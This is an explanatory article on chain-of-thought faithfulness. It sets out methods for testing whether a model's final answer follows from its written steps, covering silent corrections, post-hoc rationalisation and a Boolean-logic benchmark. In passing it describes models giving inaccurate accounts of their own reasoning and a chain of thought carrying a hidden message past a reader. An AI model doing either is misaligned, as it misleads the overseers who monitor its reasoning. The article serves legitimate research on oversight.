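# Does a language model's written reasoning determine its answer? Testing by following the stated steps

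## What would it mean for written reasoning to determine the answer?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question outright or write out intermediate reasoning first. The text of that reasoning is called the model's chain of thought. Instructions such as "think step by step" can prompt a model to produce one, and developers also train models to do so without being asked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the hypotenuse, squares the legs and adds them to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to reach its final answer of 30 cm.

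A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It writes its thinking text, which can run to many pages, then a marker, then the final answer. The final answer is also generated text, and nothing in how the model works forces it to agree with the thinking text, so the model can arrive at 30 in its thinking and still answer 32.

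Readers of a chain of thought tend to assume that its steps produced the answer. One way to test this is to have a follower (a person, a second model or a program) carry out the steps as written, mistakes included. The follower's result is called the followed answer, and a divergence is a case where it differs from the model's final answer. People mean several things by "the steps determined the answer", and how much a divergence or an agreement proves depends on which meaning is intended.

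### Two routes from question to answer

A model computes each token from all the text before it, including the question, any instructions and everything it has written so far. So when it writes "30", it can use both the question and the chain of thought. It can take the 13 from its fifth step and do the addition. It can also work from the 5 and the 12 in the question, or draw on a memory of the 5-12-13 triangle, a common textbook example. It may do several of these at once. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models often reach the same conclusion by more than one internal path.

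Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. On the route P → C → A, the question shapes the text and the text shapes the answer. On the route P → A, the question shapes the answer directly and the text is a bystander. They express the absence of the direct route as

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

which means that someone who already had the chain of thought would learn almost nothing more about the answer from seeing the prompt. They call this property completeness.

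To produce one token, a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform without writing anything down. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that any longer sequential calculation has to pass through the written tokens (CoT stands for chain of thought). If so, the text written for a hard enough problem is part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues, who are much more sceptical of chains of thought, take this argument seriously and conclude that faithfulness has to be judged task by task. The limit is also changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain.

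### Four properties that come apart

A chain of thought is sufficient when it contains enough to fix the final answer without further solving. The triangle chain is sufficient, but a chain consisting only of "find the hypotenuse, then add the sides" is not, because the reader still has to do the sums. Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency as H_q(A | C), an outside model q's remaining uncertainty (entropy) about the answer given the chain. They use an outside model because testing the chain on the model that wrote it would be circular. The entropy is low whenever q strongly favors one answer, even if the original model gave a different one. Following the stated steps produces an answer that can be compared with the original model's.

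A model's answer causally depends on its chain of thought if changing the chain would change the answer. Jia and colleagues call this necessity and point out that it can't be determined from a transcript alone. Testing it requires altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. A model that would have answered 30 whatever it wrote can still produce a sufficient chain, even though its answer doesn't depend on that chain. An answer can also depend on a chain that isn't sufficient. Barez and colleagues describe work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after suitable training. Those answers depend on the dots, but a reader couldn't work them out from the dots.

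A derivation is valid if each step follows correctly from the problem and the earlier steps. Suppose a model writes that the square root of 169 is 14, adds 5, 12 and 14, and answers 31 because of that slip. The derivation is invalid, but it is sufficient, the answer depends on it, and it accurately records how the model went wrong, which is what someone debugging the model would want.

The last property, faithfulness, is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the final answer. An account can be valid without being faithful. In a study summarised by Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60), while other features handled the addition itself. When the researchers asked how it had got the sum,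 the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is sound and gives 95, but the description left out the lookup. The model gave this account after answering, but it could just as well invent one beforehand. A faithful account can also be insufficient. If a model writes "I cannot work this out, so I will guess" and then guesses B, the statement may be entirely honest, but a reader could not derive B from it.

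Researchers do not use these words consistently. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, count reasoning text as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. Taken literally, this definition would make the derivation of 31 unfaithful. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring chains of thought, also treats erroneous intermediate steps as failures of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues include soundness, their word for correct reasoning, among four conditions they call jointly necessary for a faithful explanation, but they concede that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. A reported rate of "unfaithful" reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property the researchers measured.

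### Two senses of "determines"

A chain of thought can determine the answer in two senses. It can imply the answer, meaning that a reader who accepts the steps will reach it, or it can cause the model to give that answer. Anyone with the text can check whether it implies the answer by following the steps. Causation also involves the model that wrote the text, so following the steps provides only evidence about whether the text caused the answer.

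Two papers make similar distinctions between how a model uses its written steps and how those steps read. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses small artificial problems in which a question e₁ leads to an intermediate step e₂ and then to a solution e₃. A match between the model's chain and the correct one cannot distinguish real stepwise reasoning from an explanation made up to fit. The experimenter therefore replaces e₂ with a step that does not match e₁ and checks whether the solution follows the question or the altered step. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes how much a model actually conditions each step on the earlier ones from how much the meaning of the steps suggests it should.

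A chain can meet one sense and fail the other even when the followed answer and the final answer agree. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". This is a hint, a cue in the prompt that points to one answer. A model may copy the line as its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the source. A follower who takes the steps as written will also reach 32, so the comparison won't reveal that the chain omits the reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of causal dependence because, they argue, the written steps are not the fundamental reason for the conclusion. Under the narrower definition, the problem is that the chain omits the source of the copied line. The answer may well depend on that line, since a model that had written 30 there might have answered 30.

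A disagreement between the follower's answer and the model's also needs careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues discuss an example from Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model calculates a hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 when it adds up the three sides. This is a silent correction, meaning that the model reaches the right final answer without retracting an earlier error. A follower who uses the 16 gets 33 instead of 30. The difference is good evidence that the 13 came from somewhere other than the written calculation. It does not show that the written reasoning had no effect, because, as Barez and colleagues note, even the wrong step may have helped the model reach its conclusion.

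### Faithful and merely plausible

Researchers worried about convincing but inaccurate explanations before reasoning models existed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed methods for explaining the decisions of language-processing systems and found that researchers often confused plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's decision. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it would lead the judge to trust an inaccurate account of that reasoning.

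An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct outputs, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They also rule out using correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

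Following the steps meets these rules reasonably well. The follower carries out the chain of thought without rating it, and the result is compared with the model's own answer, right or wrong. The test resembles what Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. If the explanation leads to a different decision from the model's, that counts against its faithfulness. A matching decision doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because different reasoning can produce the same output, as with the sum of 36 and 59.

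Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it futile to ask whether an explanation is faithful, yes or no, because any explanation simplifies and critics can always find an input on which it fails. They wanted a graded measure to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. The question has since become more important in practice. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7% build a method or a safety argument that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

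### When the answer runs wholly through the text

One possible definition requires the final answer to be a function of the chain of thought alone, with no direct route from the question to the answer. According to nostalgebraist, much of the early research in effect tested for this property, because nobody knew enough about how models work internally to compare the text with the real process. The objection to this definition is that the property is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

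Written reasoning can be an accurate report even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the text and the answer can have a common cause. On an easy question, the model may have the solution before it writes a word, and then both report its reasoning and give the answer from what it already has. Dependence doesn't guarantee an accurate report either, because the answer could depend on the text in a way no reader can see. A model might write what looks like an argument from B to A while the wording also carries a hidden message that the answer is A because of C. The answer then depends on the text, but the visible argument is not the reason for it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* tries to measure this kind of excess, where a model relies on earlier steps more than their meaning can account for.

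The post also gives a reason to doubt that the property is desirable. Suppose an experimenter asks which language most people in Paris speak, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and everyone in France speaks Italian. If you get your voice back for the last word and correctly say "French", the experimenter would count your answer as unfaithful, because the stated steps lead to the false answer "Italian". A model that has to finish a chain of reasoning someone else has corrupted is in much the same position.

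This somewhat weakens experiments that edit the text, but it has less effect on following the stated steps, because that test leaves the model's words unchanged. It also supports a milder view of omissions. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting an influence may make a chain of thought incomplete without making it unfaithful, because any linear narrative has to compress what happens inside a model.

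Jia and colleagues would not count the common-cause case as faithful, because they require the text to help cause the answer. The case still seems coherent, and it is a good reason to distinguish causal dependence from faithfulness. But it gives little reassurance to anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought. If the answer would have been the same whatever the model wrote, the model can get the answer right even when the text is inaccurate. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, saw no strong reason to expect faithfulness from post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes once its conclusion is already certain. Such reasoning may be accurate, or it may be a rationalisation that argues for an answer something else determined.

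## How is an answer obtained by following the written steps and nothing else?

Suppose someone has three boxes of 4 pens each, plus 6 loose pens, and gives away 5, leaving 13. A model writes 3 × 4 = 14, then 14 + 6 = 20, then 20 − 5 = 15, but gives 13 as its final answer. Following those steps as written leads to 15, which diverges from the model's answer. If the follower instead corrects the first line to 12, the result is 13 and the divergence is missed. Most of the choices in the procedure are meant to stop the follower from solving the problem.

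### The procedure

1. Collect the chain of thought and the final answer from the same run of the model.
2. Delete the final answer and any line that announces it, such as "so 13 pens are left".
3. Give the rest to a follower, with instructions to carry out each step as written, correct nothing, and report "undetermined" where the text does not settle the matter.
4. Put the two answers into the same form, so that 1.5 m matches 150 cm and "B" matches the value of option B.
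5. Compare them.

The deletion matters because a follower could otherwise copy the answer instead of getting it from the steps. Lanham and colleagues noted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model almost always states its answer in the last steps of its chain of thought. They avoided paraphrasing whole chains because the model would trivially have given the same answer again. The answer can also appear early, with pages of checking after it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how chains of thought transfer between models, splits each chain into 10 segments and has a second model find the earliest one that explicitly states the complete correct answer, without solving the task. The same search would work here if it looked for the model's own final answer, right or wrong.

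Deletion can go too far, because a line such as 20 − 5 = 15 is a calculation rather than an announcement of the answer. If the whole line stays, the follower only has to read off the last number, but if the 15 is deleted, the follower still has to do the subtraction. This choice can change the test's result. If the model had written 20 − 5 = 13 and answered 13, a follower given the whole line would agree with the model, while a follower given only 20 − 5 would answer 15. Researchers therefore need to choose one rule for all chains before they see any results.

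### Published versions

The procedure has no settled name. It is better thought of as a family of procedures, which various groups have built for different purposes.

The closest match comes from education research. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to give simulated students realistic wrong working so that they could test AI tutors. They took maths problems with flawed student reasoning from the MathDial dataset, masked the final answer, and told a model to continue the work "following your own logic exactly, even if it contains mistakes". They use the term "forward consistency" for cases where the model reaches the student's recorded wrong answer. The results show how well models can follow bad reasoning, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness because the reasoning belongs to simulated students and not to the model under test.

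*VAA-CSEC* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a derive-and-compare check to clean training data for a system that corrects faulty Chinese sentences. One model sees a faulty sentence and its correction, and writes reasoning that should lead to the correction without quoting it. A second model applies that reasoning to the faulty sentence and compares the result with the reference correction, character by character. It must answer "No" if the reasoning misses an error, faults a correct expression, leaves the result ambiguous or produces a different sentence. The first model then tries again, up to three times. This is a strict version of the test, but it compares the result with a reference answer rather than one the model reached itself. The second model also sees the reference while it derives its sentence, which could bias it towards a match. Hiding the answer from whoever follows the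 steps avoids this problem.

In *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model that wrote the reasoning also follows it. *TrAC* takes the completed reasoning, adds a marker that ends the thinking and the words "The final answer is", and lets the model finish the sentence. Across five mathematical benchmarks and three model families, the new answer matched the original on 87.6% of correct responses but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign of a wrong answer, and checking for one takes little computation. The test is less suited to finding silent corrections, because the model can still see the question and isn't told to preserve mistakes. A model that silently corrected 15 to 13 the first time may well do so again, and the two answers would then match.

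Other researchers give a judge both the reasoning and the answer. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether a derivation in quantum field theory justifies its final answer. This method suits long symbolic work that a follower might have trouble carrying out. But because the judge is shown the answer, it may accept a weak last step that a follower would not have taken.

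### Accepting results or redoing operations

"Carry out each step as written" is ambiguous when a step contains both an operation and its result. In the pens example, the operation 3 × 4 and the result 14 conflict. A follower can treat them in three ways:

- Accept every written result. The numbers are 14, 20 and 15, and the followed answer is 15.
- Redo each operation on the numbers in its own line. The first line now gives 12, but the second still begins with 14, so the followed answer is again 15.
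- Redo each operation and carry the new result forward. The numbers become 12, 18 and 13, and the divergence disappears.

The first two policies agree here only because the error comes early. Suppose the error is in the last step instead, and the model writes 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 6 = 18 and 18 − 5 = 15. Under the first policy, accepting the written results gives 15. Under the second, redoing the last operation gives 13. A final answer of 13 would then differ from the first policy's result but match the second's, and a final answer of 15 would do the reverse.

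Accepting the written results tests whether the numbers on the page lead to the final answer. A program that runs the operations usually recomputes each result and carries it forward, which tests whether the model's method leads to that answer when executed properly. That test is useful, but it necessarily hides silent corrections. To detect them, the follower should be told explicitly to accept the written results, because a follower told only to "correct nothing" may redo a sum without considering it a correction.

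### Showing or hiding the question

Ikram and colleagues show the follower the problem along with the written steps. This helps when the steps refer to details given only in the problem. For example, "now add the loose ones" can't be followed without knowing that there were 6 loose pens. But a follower that can see the problem can also solve it without using the steps.

Hiding the question from the follower makes the test of sufficiency stricter. In multiple-choice tasks, the follower can still see the answer options. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025), the follower gets another model's reasoning and the answer options, sometimes without the question, and has to judge the options by the reasoning's conclusions alone.

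Hiding the question still leaves a follower some of the information needed to solve it. The line 3 × 4 = 14 contains the 3 and the 4, and the 6 and the 5 appear further down. A follower that notices the error can work out 13 from the text alone. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this type. Models given only a corrupted chain of thought, without the question, still often reached the right final answer, especially the larger models.

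The test is worth running both with and without the question. If the steps no longer determine an answer once the question is removed, they relied on it for information. A chain that leads to 15 without the question and 13 with it was probably corrected by the follower.

### Strong and weak followers

Ikram and colleagues found that using the most capable model available as the follower can backfire. They measured how often each follower reached the student's wrong answer, how often it repaired the work and reached the correct one, and how often it reached neither.

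| Follower | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to follow | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four, was the worst at following the written steps. With five worked examples in the prompt, its match rate rose only to 25.7%, and its repair rate stayed at about 70%. The best was a small model that the researchers had trained to continue flawed reasoning without correcting it. It almost never repaired anything, but it matched the student's answer only 70.2% of the time. Its training may also have taught it which mistakes students in this dataset tend to make, so that match rate might not carry over to chains of thought from reasoning models.

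Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, found nearly the opposite. Each of 60 questions was about what a short Python program does, and one wrong option matched a known misconception among beginners. Models had to answer as if they held that misconception. Claude Opus 5 picked the matching option 96.7% of the time. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised for programming, picked it 45% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.3% of the time. In its reasoning, it adopts the misconception, then switches midway to solving the problem. Both models could answer almost all of the questions correctly when asked to, so a lack of programming knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

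The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say why they disagree. One likely reason is that Yeltekin and Bauer stated the wrong rule outright and offered its consequence as an option, whereas Ikram and colleagues' followers had to infer the mistake and its consequence from partial working. If so, an instruction such as "use 14 wherever the text uses 14" should work better than a general request to preserve errors. Either way, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will follow the steps, so researchers have to measure this on chains where they already know the followed answer.

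### Retractions and unsettled text

Reasoning models often correct earlier steps in their written reasoning. The follower should apply these corrections, because "correct nothing" only forbids it from adding its own. If the pens chain continued "wait, 3 × 4 is 12, so 18, and 13 left", a good follower would reach 13. Long chains can also contain whole approaches that the model tries and drops, and the follower has to leave those out.

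*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses an evaluating model to check whether each step belongs to the line of reasoning that leads directly to the answer, and whether the original model later tried a different approach and built on that instead. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' physics benchmark, an incorrect step counts against a correct answer only if the model never corrects the step.

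Some written reasoning does not settle on one answer. A chain might reach 15, add "checking another way: 13", and stop. *Beg to Differ* (2025), which classifies mismatches between reasoning and answers across languages, has a category for reasoning that concludes with more than one option and no clear preference. In the procedure above, the result is "undetermined". Han and colleagues instead count an ambiguous derivation as a failure, while Liu and colleagues exclude answers with too little derivation to assess.

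*Cascaded Information Disclosure* requires the reader to choose the closest option even when none matches. This can hide a difference between the answer the steps lead to and the answer the model gave. If the pens problem offered only 13 and 20 as options, a reader who reached 15 would have to pick 13, and the model would appear to have followed its own steps.

### When only a summary is available

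These methods require the chain of thought, which researchers don't have for some leading models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the thinking text users see is a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and developers may receive no summary at all. Developers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, to pass back to the model in later turns. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the same is true of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

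Following a summary tests the summary rather than the original reasoning. A summary such as "found the total and subtracted the pens given away" doesn't determine a result, however detailed the original was. If the summary corrects 14 to 12, the follower reaches 13 and misses a real divergence between the written steps and the model's answer. If the summary includes a slip but omits the model's retraction of it, the follower finds a divergence that the original doesn't contain.

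Yu and colleagues' method also has to add words to the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. According to the migration guide, researchers can't start the model's reply for it on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They can still ask for full working in the visible response and test that, but the model writes this separate text after its hidden reasoning, so the result isn't direct evidence about the hidden reasoning. Models with downloadable weights don't have this limitation.

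### The divergence rate and its correction

The divergence rate is the number of divergences divided by the number of chains with a determined followed answer. The share of undetermined chains should be reported with it, because the way they are counted can change the rate a lot. If 1,000 chains give 68 divergences and 150 undetermined results, the divergence rate is 68 out of 850, or 8%. Counting the undetermined chains as divergences would raise it to 21.8%, and counting them as agreements would lower it to 6.8%. Published rates can use other denominators. Liu and colleagues, for example, divide by the number of correct final answers.

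Followers make mistakes, so the observed rate is not the true one. Call the observed rate *o* and the true rate *t*. The follower reports a divergence in a fraction *d* of the chains that have one (the detection rate) and in a fraction *f* of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). Then

o = d·t + f·(1 − t),

and solving for the true rate gives

t = (o − f) / (d − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that act as judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals.

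If the observed divergence rate is 8%, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 90%, the true divergence rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 chains, roughly 35 diverge. The follower catches 32 of them and raises about 48 false alarms among the other 965. So three in five reported divergences are the follower's mistakes, even though the follower is fairly good.

The detection and false-alarm rates come from planted test cases. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a suitable method, in which a model inserts a single error into a partial solution, such as a changed number or operator, so that anyone who follows it gets a wrong answer. To measure detection, researchers can carry the error through the later lines and leave the original final answer in place. The pens example could be built this way from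 a correct solution.

Measuring false alarms requires chains whose steps do lead to their final answers. The set should include both correct chains and flawed chains with matching wrong answers, such as 14, 20, 15 and a final answer of 15. A follower that corrects the error in that chain gets 13 and reports a divergence that isn't real.

Ikram and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 70.4% of flawed chains and, in another 8%, reached neither the correct answer nor the one the steps lead to. If those chains had ended in the correct answer, the model would have detected only 29.6% of the divergences. If they had ended in the wrong answer that the steps lead to, it would have raised false alarms on 78.4%. The formula works only when the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, so it is useless for such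 a follower. The model would probably do well on sound chains, so its overall false-alarm rate depends on how many wrong answers the sample contains. It therefore makes sense to estimate the rates separately for right and wrong final answers.

Even with a good follower, the corrected divergence rate can be uncertain. If the 5% false-alarm rate comes from 5 alarms in 100 test cases, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If it is 8%, the corrected divergence rate is zero. If it is higher, the corrected rate is negative, which is meaningless. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists such negative results among the method's limitations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply when the detection and false-alarm rates are close together.

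A very low observed rate isn't reassuring by itself either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in customer-transaction agents, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

The correction also assumes that followers behave the same way on planted and natural cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when it used a model to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On a test set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in both figures by resampling 10,000 times. But the test set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, and the researchers called it plausible but untested that the error rates carried over to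 those pairs. Rates measured on planted slips could likewise fail to carry over to natural ones. A wrong product is easy to spot, and a follower may be more likely to fix it than a subtle error in a long derivation.

Follower error affects published comparisons too. Ikram and colleagues generated 26,584 flawed solutions. A judge gave 67.3% of them the top score for realism, but their fine-tuned follower reached the intended wrong answer from only 42.9%. They conclude that plausibility is a poor guide to whether reasoning leads to the intended answer. They may be right, but in testing this follower recovered only 70.2% of the recorded answers. If every test chain led to its recorded answer, and the follower never reached one by luck, the 42.9% would be corrected to about 61%. Much of the gap between the realism and follower results could then come from follower error.

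### Reading the outcomes

Comparing the answer reached by following the written steps with the model's own answer shows only that they agree, that they differ, or that the result is undetermined. Telling the two main kinds of difference apart also requires knowing the correct answer and checking whether the steps are valid.

| Outcome | In the pens problem | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
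|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Steps lead to 13, final answer 13; or steps lead to 15, final answer 15 | The text is enough to fix the answer | The follower corrected an error; a line with the answer survived deletion |
| Sound steps, another answer | 12, 18, 13; final answer 15 | The model departed from its reasoning at the end, through a copying slip or some other influence | A mistake in extracting the answer or matching an option letter |
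| Wrong steps, right answer | 14, 20, 15; final answer 13 | Silent correction; the answer came from the question, from memory or from unwritten work | The follower missed a retraction or made a slip |
| Undetermined | "Count the pens and subtract"; final answer 13 | The text is not sufficient, and some of the work happened elsewhere | The researcher hid a question the text relied on, deleted too much or had only a summary |

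Agreement is also compatible with post-hoc rationalisation.

### Comparison with information-theoretic sufficiency

A more abstract definition of sufficiency is the condition that Jia and colleagues call completeness, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0: the question adds nothing about the answer once the chain of thought is known. To estimate it, they block the model's attention from the answer back to the prompt, so that the answer can draw on the question only through the chain of thought. They then measure how far the model's probabilities for each answer move:

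D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ).

The result is zero if blocking the question doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. In the pens example, a model that answers 13 with the question visible and 15 with it blocked would get a high value, and following the steps would also show a difference.

The two tests can disagree. The text contains 3, 4, 6 and 5, so the model might recompute 13 from those numbers even with the question blocked. In that case the question adds nothing and the chain meets the definition, although its written results lead to 15. Under the definition, any information in the text counts, while a follower has to use the text as an argument. A chain that only restated the problem in full would meet the definition, but a follower would call the answer undetermined.

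Blocking attention also requires access to the model's internals, although an outside model can stand in for the original. Jia and colleagues also found the measure unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after training. Following the steps requires only the text, and it gives a result that a person can inspect for each chain.

The measure in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* answers a different question again. It treats the problem as known throughout and looks for dependence on earlier steps beyond those that support the answer:

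I(Y; A_{≤n} \ σ(Y) | q, σ(Y)),

where Y is the final answer, q the problem, A_{≤n} all the written steps and σ(Y) the steps that support the answer. If the model took 13 straight from the problem and ignored its steps, this quantity would be zero. The measure finds hidden reliance on the text, so it would miss a case like the pens, in which the model relies on the text too little.

### Comparison with entailment scores

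Another approach is to score whether the reasoning entails the answer. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, combine four measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- the validity of the individual steps
- the support the reasoning gives to the answer
- the agreement among answers when the model tries the problem several times
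- the similarity of the reasoning in attempts that reach the most common answer.

The support score is itself a mixture. One part is a judge's probability that the text entails the answer. The other records whether the answer moves in the expected direction when someone edits an important step. The overall score is a weighted geometric mean,

100 × exp( Σ wₘ log sₘ ),

where sₘ are the four measurements and wₘ their weights. If one measurement is close to zero, so is the total. With an ordinary average, three scores of 0.9 and one of zero would still come to about 0.68. The method doesn't need the correct answer, and it abstains when fewer than two edits pass its checks. Its judges must come from a different model family than the model under test, a sensible rule for choosing followers too. The paper is a framework with a preregistered study on two sets of mathematics problems, so there is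 no evidence yet of how well the score works.

The score would probably penalize the pens chain, since 3 × 4 = 14 is invalid and the text doesn't support 13. But it would also penalize the same chain with a final answer of 15, where the model did exactly what it wrote. Following the steps gives 15, so it distinguishes the two cases. However, a follower who accepts written results can miss errors that cancel out. Given 3 × 4 = 14, 14 + 6 = 18 and 18 − 5 = 13, the follower would agree with the model's answer of 13, while a step-by-step validity check would catch both errors.

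*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) similarly includes the consistency between reasoning and answer in a broader score for detecting factual errors. Combined scores like these may be better at predicting whether an answer is wrong, but you can't tell from a low score whether the final answer departed from the steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates whether a person can read a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed, and specifies that neither rating measures consistency with the final answer.

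## How often do sound steps end in a different answer?

The clearest cases come from simple logic, where a program can check every step. The Novel Operator Test, a benchmark from 2026, uses Boolean operators, which take two values, each True or False, and return one. AND, for example, returns True only if both inputs are True. The benchmark gives some operators invented names, such as BLIF, TARN and ZENT, so that a model can't rely on its memory of a familiar word. The prompt supplies the truth table, which lists the result for every pair of inputs. The model must then evaluate a chain in which each result feeds into the next operation. The number of operations, called the depth, ranges from 1 to 10.

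ZENT has this truth table:

| First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | False | True |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | False |

Suppose the problem is (A ZENT B) ZENT C, and A, B and C are all True. The first step is True ZENT True, which is False. The second is False ZENT True, which is True, so the answer is True. If a model writes both steps correctly and then answers False, its steps are sound but its answer doesn't follow from them.

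All 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors in the main run came at depth 7. In each one, its seven steps were right, but it answered False when the correct answer was True. Ten of the errors were on ZENT, eight on DREM, five on TARN and eight on the ordinary operator IF-THEN, so unfamiliar operators can't be the whole explanation. ZENT is XOR ("one or the other but not both") under an invented name, yet Claude made no errors on XOR itself. This gap is rather odd, because the researchers found no significant effect of the name alone when they compared the two.

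The figure of 31 out of 31 is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often Claude departs from its steps. A better measure comes from a second run with newly generated problems, in which Claude made 34 errors of the same kind on 300 problems at depth 7, or about 11%. In a third experiment, the researchers mixed different operators within each chain, at depths 3, 5 and 7. Claude made 19 errors on 300 problems, and 17 of them, or just under 6% of all the problems, had correct steps.

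Claude's accuracy recovered at depth 8, so the problem doesn't simply grow with length. The researchers hypothesize that at depth 7 chains first become too long for Claude to pick out the answer reliably, and that Claude works more cautiously on longer chains.

The other four models did not show the same weakness on single-operator chains. The reasoning model o3-mini made almost no errors up to depth 10. GPT-4o struggled mainly at depth 2, where it often answered without any working. It got only 36% of the TARN problems right at that depth, in responses that averaged 5 tokens. In a separate experiment, asking it to show its work raised its score from 33% to 100%. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong responses on another invented operator at depth 9 averaged 2 tokens. These failures are of a different kind, because a model that writes no steps can't depart from them. At depth 5, QwQ-32B got 78% of the DREM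 problems right and at least 98% on every other operator. Because of the cost, the researchers tested it beyond that depth only at depths 7 and 10. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.

### Reading the answer from Claude's steps

The researchers then ran what was in effect the test of following the written steps. They presented Claude's 31 chains in new conversations and asked what value each one led to. Claude read the right value from all 31, and GPT-4o from 30. The steps were therefore sufficient to reach the right answer, and Claude could follow them even though it had originally answered wrongly. Short lines of logic with their results written out are very easy to follow, so follower error is not much of a concern here.

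Random variation doesn't explain the errors either. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model chooses the most likely token, so random sampling can't cause a wrong answer. Claude's error rate stayed stable at temperatures from 0 to 1.

Claude made 34 errors on 300 problems with the standard prompt, but none on the same problems with a different prompt. The new prompt listed the steps in order, told the model to look up the relevant row of the truth table for each one, and left a blank for the result. The final answer came on the last line.

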